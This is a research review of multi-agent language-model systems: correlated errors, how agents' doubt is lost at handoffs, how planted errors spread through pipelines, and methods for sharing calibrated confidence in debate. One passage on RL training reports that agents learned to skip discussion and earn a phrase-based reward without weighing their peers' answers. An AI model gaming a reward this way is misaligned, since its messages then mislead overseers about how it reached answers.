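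*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even good forecasters with separate information would err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so part of this correlation doesn't come from shared flaws.

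*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting companies or model families. This is especially important for strong models, which a developer would most want to combine.

Debate adds another kind of double counting, because agents repeat their answers in every round. Suppose all five agents in a group give the same wrong answer for three rounds. If an agent starts with counts of 2 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and adds every answer, including its own, its counts become 2 and 17. Its belief in the right answer falls from 50% to about 11%. If all five made the mistake for the same reason, their answers should count only once, which would lower the belief to 40%.

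Real debates often end in agreement on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which agents disagreed at first. After three rounds, the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). Some of these groups would also have reached a wrong answer by voting without debate, but their votes would have been split.

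## How doubt is lost when one agent reports to another

Agents that vote or debate work on the same question, so each has some basis for disagreeing with the others. In a relay, one agent finishes its part of a task and hands the result to an orchestrator or to the next agent in a pipeline. The receiver usually hasn't seen the evidence behind the result, and because it has a different task, it has no answer of its own to compare with the result. It often gets only the conclusion, as a sentence, a number or a field in a form. This is how B, the orchestrator in the Suez example, came to report 1859 as a fact.

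### Why a handoff can create confidence

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because of the form in which agents pass on their work. Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent can be confident or hesitant and still produce the same output.
2. The output looks valid. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a fluent answer looks well reasoned.
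3. The receiver takes this valid form as a sign that the content is reliable.
4. Later steps build on the output, so the system becomes more committed to something it should have questioned at the handoff.

One paper illustrates the loss of doubt with an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case the agent gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its belief over the options, is 0.23 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, about the maximum for three options. The agent sends the same query both times, so nothing the search tool receives shows how unsure the agent was.

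Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish inheriting uncertainty from re-estimating it. A receiver inherits uncertainty if the output comes with some sign of the sender's doubt, and re-estimates it if it gets only the output and has to judge the risk itself. Identical outputs must get the same estimate if the receiver uses only the output, so it will rate the 95% query and the 36% query as equally risky.

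Receivers often have more to go on than the sender's output. If agent A reports the year a canal opened, agent B can look it up and find 1869 without learning how sure A was. Checking gives B evidence about the claim itself, which matters more than A's confidence. Passing on the sender's doubt is most useful when checking every claim is impractical, because the receiver can use it to choose which ones to check. This only works if the sender is less sure when it is wrong.

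### How much doubt reaches the receiver

Shi and colleagues tested how well a receiver could detect a sender's doubt from different kinds of message. The sender, a very small model called Qwen-1.5B, searched the web to answer questions that require facts from several sources. It answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and labelled the sender unsure if the answers fell into many groups. A predictor then had to infer that label from what the sender passed on.

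| What the receiver got | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |

Passing on the sender's internal representations worked best, with an AUROC of 0.874 and an accuracy of 89.3%. The sender was unsure on about 79% of the full set of 600 questions. If the test used the same labels in the same proportions, always guessing "unsure" would have matched or beaten the accuracy of all three rows of the table.

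The sender was unsure on 78% of the questions the dataset marks as easy, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones, so a receiver couldn't have worked out the sender's doubt from how difficult the question looked.

The predictor only had to detect doubt, not continue the task, so this test doesn't show whether receivers trust fragile answers too much. The labels also record whether the sender was unsure, not whether it was wrong.

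In another comparison, closer to the main argument, Shi and colleagues report that with every model they tested, receivers were less overconfident when they got an uncertainty signal. They don't describe how they ran this comparison, though an appendix covers the other test in detail. A receiver can also become less overconfident by doubting everything, including right answers, so the result would need a measure such as AUROC to show whether the receiver's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

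Even if a message preserves the sender's confidence, that confidence may not indicate whether the sender is right. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3.5-27B's confidence separated its successful runs from its failed ones on multi-step customer-service tasks. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.485 on airline tasks and 0.523 on retail tasks, about the same as guessing. Its token probabilities did much worse, at 0.205 and 0.301, because they were usually higher in the failed runs. In the paper's main comparison, token probabilities scored 0.547 for the same model and benchmark, so these figures depend heavily on the set-up.

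The steps an agent took can be a better sign of failure than its stated or measured confidence. Ma and colleagues compared MiniMax-M2.7 runs whose token probabilities looked almost equally confident. Methods based on those probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.5 for detecting failed runs, no better than chance. A score that also used the run's history, such as repeated actions and error messages, reached about 0.85. The study tested single agents with no handoffs, but a worker that condenses its run into a short report usually leaves out this history, so the receiver loses some of the best evidence that the run went wrong.

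### Where the hedge drops out

Agents that pass on text can hedge, so a handoff doesn't have to hide doubt. The hedge also has to survive each later agent's rewriting. Suppose that A had been careful about the Suez Canal and that its finding then passed through three more agents:

| Agent | What it writes |
|---|---|
| A, the researcher | "One source gives 1859, but that may be when construction began. About 40% confident." |
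| First summariser | "The canal probably opened in 1859." |
| Agent filling in a table of facts | "Opened: 1859" |
| Report writer | "In the decade after the canal opened in 1859, shipping routes changed." |

The first summariser drops the reason for the doubt and turns 40% into "probably", which suggests more than 50%. The table has a date field but no field for uncertainty, so the rest of the hedge is lost there. The report writer then mentions the date in a sentence about shipping. A reader who checks the main claim, that routes changed, may not think to check the year. No agent invented anything, and each version is a reasonable summary of the one before.

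*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that when models repeatedly paraphrased the same texts, they gradually replaced words such as "may" and "suggest" with more certain ones. The medical texts had 4.84 such hedges per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the other collection, so they had more hedges that could be lost. The rewritten medical reports stayed close in meaning to the originals by a standard similarity measure, even as their certainty changed. A developer who used that measure to check summaries would probably miss the lost hedges.

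A numerical confidence score is easier to preserve than a hedge, but it doesn't show what the doubt is about. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. An agent might report only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Adding "60% confident" would warn the receiver, but the receiver might then search for Zimmer's birthplace again when it should ask which composer the user means.

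### How small doubts add up

Even accurate workers can produce an unreliable conclusion if it depends on all of them. Suppose a report's conclusion needs five findings, each of which is right 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

If an agent reports five independent findings, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. With ten findings, it is 35%. For a 90% chance that all five are right, each would have to be 97.9% likely to be right.

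Suppose an orchestrator's conclusion is right only if five independent findings are all right, and each finding comes from a calibrated worker that states 90% confidence. The chance that all five are right is about 59%, so if the orchestrator copies the 90% onto its conclusion, the conclusion is overconfident by 31 percentage points. If the orchestrator leaves out the figures, as reports often do, the reader may take the conclusion as certain.

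The 59% figure depends on the workers making mistakes independently. All five are right 90% of the time if they always fail on the same tasks, but only 50% of the time if no two ever fail together. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their figure is probably above 59%. Later agents can also correct mistakes. If they fix half of them, the 59% rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%. We therefore can't tell from this calculation how errors grow in a real pipeline, because that depends on how many the receivers catch.

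### Planted errors in a four-agent pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed planted errors through a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent copies figures from company filings. An analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a writer turns them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent sees only the text the previous one wrote. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in the researcher's output, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

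In one illustration, a researcher agent reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when it was $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, the writer blames the rise on supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned. Anyone with the filing could have corrected the researcher's figure in seconds. Checking the growth rate takes two figures and a calculation, and checking the explanation requires first finding out whether costs rose that much.

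The planted errors became harder to detect as they passed from agent to agent. The table shows the share that GPT-4o and a simple program found in each agent's output. GPT-4o worked without sources, and the program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output of | GPT-4o | Program with the correct figures | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
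| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar describe the 23.7% that neither detector found in the final report as errors that survived unnoticed. Some of them may have gone undetected because the writer left them out. In a second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents and no checks, the planted figure appeared in 92.2% of the analyst's outputs, 65.9% of the writer's and 60.7% of the final reports. But a growth rate calculated from a wrong figure can stay in the report after the figure itself is removed, so 60.7% may understate the damage.

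Stronger models were better at spotting errors without sources. In the researcher's output, where errors were easiest to find, detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Singh and Pawar project that the best model would find only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report, but they didn't test this. They also don't report how often the models flagged correct figures, so some of the high rates could come from models that flag figures indiscriminately.

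In the second experiment, Singh and Pawar compared a check at the end of the pipeline with the same check at every handoff. The final reports contained 60.7% of the planted figures with no check, 58.4% with the end check, and 16.2% with checks at every handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method, but the end check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent. A final check that could send the report back might do much better.

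Singh and Pawar also overestimate how quickly errors become irrecoverable. The three checks, in order, found 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, and they infer that nearly 90% are beyond recovery once they are part of the writer's text. But these are shares of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. Only 24.6% of the planted figures were still there at the last check. Of the figures still in the text at each check, the three checks found about 78%, 74% and 43%.

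The first check caught most of the errors found, and the other two together caught only another 1.5% of the errors. This supports checking a claim before another agent builds on it. It also suggests that the checks mostly missed the same errors, and that adding more checks of the same kind would catch few others.

A warning at the handoff often failed to remove an error immediately. The first check flagged 75.4% of the planted wrong figures and gave the analyst the corrections, yet 70.2% of all the planted figures still appeared in the analyst's output. So at least 60% of the flagged figures must have reappeared, perhaps next to the correction. By the end, in a third of the cases that the checks caught, the wrong figure was gone but the right one hadn't replaced it.

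### Do receivers mistake good form for reliability?

Singh and Pawar's reviewer approved reports that contained false figures, but this is weak evidence that receivers accept claims too readily. The reviewer had no sources and was told to check only internal consistency, so a report that repeated the same wrong figure throughout would pass that check.

The quality scores provide a slightly better test. Another model, also without sources, rated the finished reports from 1 to 5 for internal consistency. Reports from the pipeline with checks at every handoff were free of planted errors 68.6% of the time and scored 3.93, while reports from the pipeline with no checks were free of them 18.6% of the time and scored 4.16. This difference of 0.23 is weak evidence that a smooth report looks better than a correct one with gaps, because scores differed by more than that between two sets of reports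 that should have been about equally good. Reports from the pipeline with only an end check scored 4.44, which is 0.28 higher than reports from the pipeline with no checks, although the same unchecked process produced the text of both.

A direct test would give a receiver the same claim in a rough form and a polished one, such as a loose note and a completed data field, and measure how often it checks each. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Singh and Pawar ran one. The idea that receivers trust a claim because of its form therefore has the least support of the four premises, though it would explain the losses well.

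### When receivers can correct the sender

Some chains of agents reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents answer questions on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new one. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of it lacked factual support. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

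They also matched individual claims from one answer to the next. Agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of these claims and made 7.3% worse. Another 15.2% either disappeared or were true claims that an agent needlessly distorted or removed. This may explain why factual accuracy fell slightly over the three answers, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Most of the improvement could come from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for all first answers, and Llama-3-70B's is identical to the average for all third answers, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first and Llama last. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of revising an answer from the difference between the models. When a single model revised its own answer, the score fell only from 0.418 to 0.371.

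Still, the amount of unsupported content didn't grow, although it would have if every agent had simply built on the last one's mistakes. These agents had the original question, shared a task and wrote about well-known topics, so they could compare an earlier answer with what they already knew. Singh and Pawar's agents had none of these advantages. No agent can know from general knowledge what a particular company reported in a particular year, and the analyst never saw the filing.

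In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a receiver that passes on a sender's mistake, one that corrects it, and one that replaces a right answer with a wrong one. They criticise an earlier method in which a less reliable sender can never lower the receiver's estimated risk. That method fits a receiver that copies the sender's answer, but a receiver that visibly rejects a bad answer may be more trustworthy for having done so.

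Their own method analyzes each exchange afterwards and learns two effects, one for when the sender was right and one for when it was wrong. It weights them by the sender's estimated chance of being wrong and passes the result down the chain. They tested it on groups of four Qwen3 agents with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using mathematics, medical and general questions.

In the pipelines, the method predicted errors in the final answer with an average AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.631 without the risk accumulated from earlier agents. The gain was small but appeared in all nine combinations of dataset and model size. The history of a claim therefore contains some information about its reliability that the last exchange doesn't, though the overall prediction remains poor. The study didn't measure whether errors become more common with each handoff.

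### Orchestrators and their workers

An orchestrator has more ways to check a claim than an agent in a fixed pipeline. It can ask a worker for its sources, send another worker to check, or look for itself. But it still depends on condensed reports, as the lead agent in Anthropic's research system does. The lead agent combines many of these summaries, and a hedge can be lost in each one.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that errors grew under a central coordinator, though less than among independent agents. Their figures don't show whether the coordinator repeated the errors as fact or kept the workers' doubts. Ganguly and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues, which documented errors passing between agents through their messages.

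Ganguly and colleagues tested a simple version of this arrangement, in which several specialists answered in parallel and a summariser combined their answers. On the mathematics and medical questions, their method predicted the summariser's errors better than a method that used only the summariser's task, role and answer. The average gain in AUROC was 0.023 for the smallest model, 0.087 for the middle one and 0.068 for the largest. The specialists' reports therefore contained signs of error that were missing from the final answer.

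These summarisers ran on models with at most 4 billion parameters, and Singh and Pawar's agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Today's orchestrators are far more capable, and they can often reopen a file or repeat a search, which neither group's receivers could do. To measure how often they do so, an experimenter could plant errors in workers' reports, some hedged and some not, and count how many the orchestrator checks, repeats with the hedge, or repeats as fact. The experimenter would also need to record how much extra work the checking takes, because an orchestrator that rechecks everything repeats the work it delegated.

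## Sharing calibrated confidence among debaters

Agents that answer the same question can share how confident they are, so that each can weight the others' answers accordingly. This helps only if agents are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and if 80% from one agent means the same as 80% from another. Psychologists studied the same problem in people before anyone built such systems for language models.

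### When two heads are worse than one

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person said which display it was in, and if they disagreed, they talked until they agreed. The table gives four accounts of what the pair might share and the sensitivity each predicts for the pair. In the table, s₁ and s₂ measure how well each person detects small differences in contrast.

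| What the two people share | Predicted sensitivity of the pair |
|---|---|
| Only their answers, with a coin toss when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 |
| Only their answers, but they learn from feedback who is better and follow that person | the larger of s₁ and s₂ |
| Their answers and their confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 |
| What each saw and how reliable each one's eyesight is | √(s₁² + s₂²) |

Only the third account fitted all the results. Pairs with similar eyesight outperformed their better member, even when nobody told them which answers were right. The advantage disappeared when they could exchange answers but not talk.

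The third account also predicts when talking does harm. In this model, a person's confidence depends on how big the difference looked compared with the noise in their own vision. Two people who feel equally sure get an equal say, even if one of them sees much worse. If s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 0.3, the pair's sensitivity is 1.3/√2 = 0.92, so the better member would do better alone. The pair breaks even with its better member when s₂/s₁ is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly adding noise to one person's display, and most pairs below a ratio of 0.4 did worse than their better member, even with honest reports of confidence.

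Dishonest or mistaken confidence reports make group decisions worse. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and did worse than one person. According to *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, many studies have found that the same number or phrase can stand for very different levels of certainty in different people.

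*Does interaction matter?* describes an algorithm that always takes the more confident person's answer. It can outperform both people without any contact between them, so discussion may not be necessary. This raises the question of how much of the gain in each system below comes from the debate and how much from picking the more confident answer.

### ReConcile and DebUnc

In *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each answered a question with an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the next round, each model read all the answers, explanations and confidence scores. It also read human explanations that had corrected each peer's past mistakes, as a guide to what might convince that peer. The discussion lasted up to three rounds and ended early if the models agreed. A fixed function rescaled the confidence scores, and a vote weighted by the rescaled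 scores decided the answer.

ReConcile beat earlier methods built on the same models by up to 11.4%, mostly in tests on samples of 100 questions. But Chen and colleagues attribute the largest gains to combining different models, and report that an unweighted majority vote also worked well. Weighting votes by rescaled confidence was only slightly better, so the results provide little evidence about the value of confidence.

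DebUnc, by Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), passes each agent's uncertainty to the others in every round. It either writes the uncertainty into the prompt or changes the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token affects the next one. The agents then choose the answer by unweighted majority vote, so an agent's confidence can affect the result only through the debate.

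### ConfMAD step by step

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, compared several ways of producing and correcting the scores. Their system, ConfMAD, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4, and worked as follows:

1. Before any debate, both models answer 200 to 1,000 questions with known answers. Lin and Hooi use the results to fit a calibrator, a function that turns a raw score into a better estimate of the chance of being right.
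2. In the debate, each agent first answers alone and gets a raw score. The calibrator converts it, and the converted score goes into the debate history beside the agent's answer and reasons.
3. GPT-4o-mini reads the history and answers again. Its partner then reads the history, including this new answer, and responds. The prompt tells both agents to pay special attention to the confidence scores. This step happens twice.
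4. The system returns the answer of the agent with the higher calibrated score in the last round, and tosses a coin if the scores are equal.

The raw score can come from the token probabilities of the final answer, leaving out the reasoning before it, or from asking the model for a number between 0 and 100. Lin and Hooi tried three calibrators:

- **Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve, P = 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)), where s is the raw score. If A is 4 and B is −3, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.69 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.35.
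- **Histogram binning** groups answers by raw score and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its group. If 68 of 100 answers scored between 90 and 100 were right, every later score in that range becomes 68.
- **Temperature scaling** divides the model's logits, the numbers it turns into probabilities, by a constant. With two options and a constant of 3, a probability of 95% becomes 73%. This method works only on token probabilities.

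Platt and temperature scaling normally keep one model's scores in the same order, so they don't help separate that model's right answers from its wrong ones. In a debate, though, each model gets its own correction, which can change whose answer ranks higher. Suppose GPT-4o-mini is right 70% of the time when its raw score is 95, and Phi-4 is right 80% of the time when its raw score is 90. Calibration would rank Phi-4's answer above GPT-4o-mini's, reversing the order of the raw scores.

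### What calibration changed

Lin and Hooi counted how often the correct agent was the more confident one when two agents disagreed. The table shows their results on MMLU for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. The counts leave out disagreements in which the agents' confidence scores were equal.

| Score | Right agent more confident, first answers | Right agent more confident, after one round | Final accuracy |
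|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, raw | 129 of 212 | 27 of 99 | 80.1% |
| Token probabilities, Platt scaling | 263 of 394 | 100 of 174 | 83.5% |
| Stated, raw | 206 of 308 | 93 of 149 | 82.9% |
| Stated, Platt scaling | 216 of 326 | 83 of 149 | 83.4% |

With raw token probabilities, the more confident agent was right in only 27% of the disagreements that remained after one round, which is worse than a coin toss. Platt scaling raised this to 57%, still not far above chance.

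Bad final choices explain only part of the difference in accuracy. Choosing the less confident agent in all 99 disagreements would have raised the number of correct answers on the 2,000 test questions by 45, while Platt scaling raised it by 68. The other 23 probably came from ties and from how the agents reacted to the scores during the debate.

Stated confidence did almost as well without calibration, and removing calibration didn't consistently hurt accuracy elsewhere. Lin and Hooi compared raw scores with Platt scaling in 16 combinations of partner, benchmark and type of score. Accuracy was higher with Platt scaling in 12, lower in three and equal in one, but in half of them the difference was at most 0.5 percentage points.

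A poor calibrator can also make debate less accurate. On BIGGSM, a set of difficult arithmetic problems, Lin and Hooi used histogram binning to calibrate the confidence scores stated by GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. After one round, the agent with the right answer had the lower score in all 26 disagreements where the scores differed. Final accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 69.3% for the same debate without confidence scores.

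With stated confidence scores and Platt scaling, ConfMAD beat debate without confidence by 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points on all four benchmarks with both partners. Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. Two agents who disagree have no majority, so the system without confidence chose between their answers at random. But the agents also improved. On MMLU, Phi-4's own accuracy in the last round was 83.8% with these scores and 80.4% without any.

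The gains over a single model were less consistent. Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 82.0% on MMLU, against 83.3% for its best ConfMAD debate, and Phi-4 alone scored 76.0% on BIGGSM, higher than any version of ConfMAD. Lin and Hooi didn't compare ConfMAD with a majority vote over independent answers, a comparison that would show whether the debate was worth the extra computation.

In the Suez example, suppose A is right only 70% of the time when it states 95%, so its calibrator reduces its score to 70%. Suppose also that B's and C's scores of 45% are already calibrated. ConfMAD's rule still picks A's wrong date, 1859, because 70% is the highest score. A vote with log-odds weights picks the correct date, 1869, because with ten possible years, A's vote has a weight of 3.04 and the two votes for 1869 have a combined weight of 4.00. In this case, correcting A's overconfidence helps only if the system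 also counts how many agents gave each answer.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues criticized these methods for correcting the scores afterwards and for assuming that agents know what to do with them. They used reinforcement learning instead, a method that adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to give a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. The first reward is

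r = k [z ln w + (1 − z) ln(1 − w)],

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, k is a positive constant, and w is the stated confidence converted to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

A model gets the highest average reward by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average reward (with k = 1) is −0.61 for stating 70%, −0.93 for stating 95% and −1.39 for stating 99%. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily.

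Training on a random sample of questions had difficulty converging because the models were mostly right and kept stating a confidence of 10, which left little variation to learn from. Training worked better on harder questions that the models got right about half the time. After training, AUROC on hard questions rose from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama and from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen, while accuracy rose by only about one point.

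The reported Brier scores are harder to trust. Qwen's fell from 0.212 to 0.046, but an accuracy of 57.8% and an AUROC of 0.754 imply a Brier score of at least about 0.060. Zhu and colleagues may have calculated the score against something other than whether the answers were correct.

A second reward trained the agents to use each other's confidence. Each agent read its peers' answers, reasons and scores, then gave a new answer and earned points for being right and for stating its confidence accurately. The agents learned to skip the discussion and output only an answer. To stop this, Zhu and colleagues added points for phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical". An agent can earn those points without weighing anything its peers wrote, so a trained agent's messages are weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

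The table shows the percentage of correct answers from ordinary debate, a majority vote and the trained agents' debate, with five agents each. Zhu and colleagues did not train the agents on the last two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Qwen trained | Llama debate | Llama vote | Llama trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.7 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
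| CommonsenseQA | 72.7 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 69.8 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| MMLU | 72.7 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| GPQA | 33.9 | 33.5 | 35.0 | 31.6 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.2 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 88.2 |

Training improved debate by 1.1 to 8.4 points, but much of that gain only brought debate back level with the vote. The trained agents gained less than one point over the vote in five of the 12 cases, and more than two points in only three. The debate runs for five rounds, so it needs 25 responses per question, compared with five for the vote.

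Zhu and colleagues also tried starting the debate with more varied answers, by sampling ten and keeping a set of five with as many distinct answers as possible. Together with the confidence training, this beat majority vote by a median of two points. They then trained agents from the same varied start with no reward for accurate confidence. The confidence reward added between −0.1 and 5.2 points, and less than one point in half of the 12 cases. Training without it therefore produced much of the benefit. The comparison also lacks a majority vote among the trained agents, which may simply have become better at answering alone.

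### One confidence score for the whole debate

The systems above use confidence to choose an answer. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio estimate how confident the system should be in its chosen answer. Two agents answer alone, read each other's reasoning once and answer again. Each of the four answers has a calibrated score, and the main method combines these scores in two steps.

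The first step decides which of its two answers each agent keeps. The agent's later answer replaces its earlier one only if its confidence rose by more than a threshold, measured in log-odds. The second step combines the two remaining scores, c₁ and c₂. If the agents agree, the system's confidence is

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)).

If they disagree, the system picks the more confident agent's answer. With c₁ as the higher score, its confidence is

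c₁(1 − c₂) / (c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)).

With scores of 80% and 70%, the system is 90% confident if the agents agree and 63% confident if they disagree. Both formulas treat the agents as independent, but they aren't once they have read each other's responses. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount, fitted on questions with known answers. The median discount was 0.65, so the agents' combined evidence counted for about two thirds as much as it would have if they were independent. In the example, this discount lowers 90% to 81%, just above the more confident agent's 80%, and 63% to 59%.

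The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. It reduced the main method's average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 for token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence, without changing the answers.

Elahi and colleagues tested the method on 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions, academic questions, and judgments about whether a text supports a position or contains hate speech. They measured how well the system's confidence ranked its answers by repeatedly discarding the least confident ones and checking the accuracy of the rest. On this measure, the main method beat a baseline in which agents debated only when they disagreed. The median gain was 2.4 points when confidence came from token probabilities and 2.2 points when the agents stated their confidence.

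The answers themselves improved little. The main method's weighted accuracy ranged from 0.9 points below that of the better single agent to 3.4 points above it, depending on the benchmark and the type of score. Ordinary debate lost 3 to 8 points on four of the five benchmarks and gained 4.4 on academic questions. A gate that lets an agent keep its first answer probably prevents many changes from right answers to wrong ones.

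The debate may have done little to improve the confidence scores. Elahi and colleagues write that combining the agents' first answers without debate was much less effective. But in their results, the median difference on the ranking measure was only 0.08 points for token probabilities, which was not statistically significant, and 0.45 points for stated confidence. If those figures are right, a developer could get nearly the same confidence scores by asking two models once and combining the results, much as the algorithm in *Does interaction matter?* does with people.

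### Scores that don't compare, carry over or get read

Fitting a separate calibrator to each model is meant to make their confidence scores comparable, but even if a model is calibrated on average, its confidence may not show whether it is right when it disagrees with another. On the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, Lin and Hooi's Platt-scaled token probabilities for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 had an expected calibration error of only 0.012 at the end of the debate. Yet in the disagreements left after one round, the right agent was more confident in 111 of 216 cases, about as often as by chance. The questions on which two agents still disagree are few and unusually difficult, so a calibrator fitted to all questions may not work on them.

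On the same tasks, GPT-4o-mini was more confident on average than Phi-4, even on questions where Phi-4 corrected it. A system that always chose the more confident agent's answer would have been wrong in many of those cases, unless the debate had already changed that answer.

Calibrators may also fail when conditions change. Lin and Hooi fitted theirs only to answers given before the debate, then applied them in every round. On BIGGSM, after Platt scaling of stated scores, the ECE on the questions used for fitting was 0.021 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.040 for Llama. After the two models debated the test questions, it was 0.226. Some of this gap comes from testing on new questions, but the debate itself also changes how sure agents are, as Vamosi's experiment showed.

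A new subject could be a larger change. Lin and Hooi fitted separate calibrators for each benchmark and didn't test any of them on another. They warn that a new dataset may require refitting. Elahi and colleagues also fitted their thresholds and discounts on the benchmark they tested. A deployed system that answers users' questions on many topics has no labelled examples for each one. Training may carry over better. On the two benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues kept out of training, their agents beat the vote by 1.5 to 6.2 points, more than on most of the others. Those results measure accuracy, though, not whether the stated confidence stayed calibrated.

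Calibrated scores help only if agents use them, and an agent may not read "70" as a 70% chance of being right. ConfMAD's prompt tells agents to check low-scoring answers more carefully, but not how to weigh another agent's 70 against their own 60. Dhayalkar's small models often moved away from a claim after a confidently worded message, so a higher score might not make an agent more likely to accept an answer.

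Researchers could test this by running the same debate with the true scores, with the scores swapped between agents, and with random scores. If the agents' answers barely changed, the benefit of sharing confidence would have to come from the choice of final answer. Neither Lin and Hooi nor Zhu and colleagues report such a test. In a later experiment on reviewing answers, both methods did worse than a system that shared no confidence.

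## Passing confidence along a chain of tasks

Unlike a debater, an agent in a chain of tasks usually has no answer of its own, so it has to decide whether to build on the sender's result or put effort into checking it.

Suppose a user asks who ruled Egypt when the Suez Canal opened. Agent A looks for the year, and agent B uses the year to find the ruler. If A reports 1859, B will find Sa'id Pasha, but the canal opened in 1869, when Isma'il Pasha ruled. If B has two searches left and knows that A is only 40% sure, it can use one to check the year and the other to find the ruler.

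### What a handoff can carry

A could pass on its doubt in four forms.

| What A attaches | Example | What B learns | Cost and requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | "1859, 40%" | How far to trust the year | A few tokens, but A must be calibrated |
| A hedge in words | "1859, but that may be when construction began" | Why the year could be wrong and what to check | More text for every later agent to read, and each must keep the hedge |
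| Rejected alternatives | "1859: 40%, 1869: 35%, other years: 25%" | Which other answers are plausible | A must produce several candidates, each with a probability |
| Internal representations | Lists of numbers from inside the model | Possibly more than A put into words | Few extra tokens, but access to the models' internals and a trained component to read them |

If A also sends the alternatives, B can revise A's answer when new evidence arrives. Suppose B finds a source whose wording is three times as likely if the canal opened in 1869 as if it opened in any other year. Multiplying A's 35% for 1869 by three and rescaling gives 62% for 1869 and 24% for 1859. If A had sent only "1859, 40%", B would know that A gave 60% to other answers, but not that 1869 was already a strong candidate.

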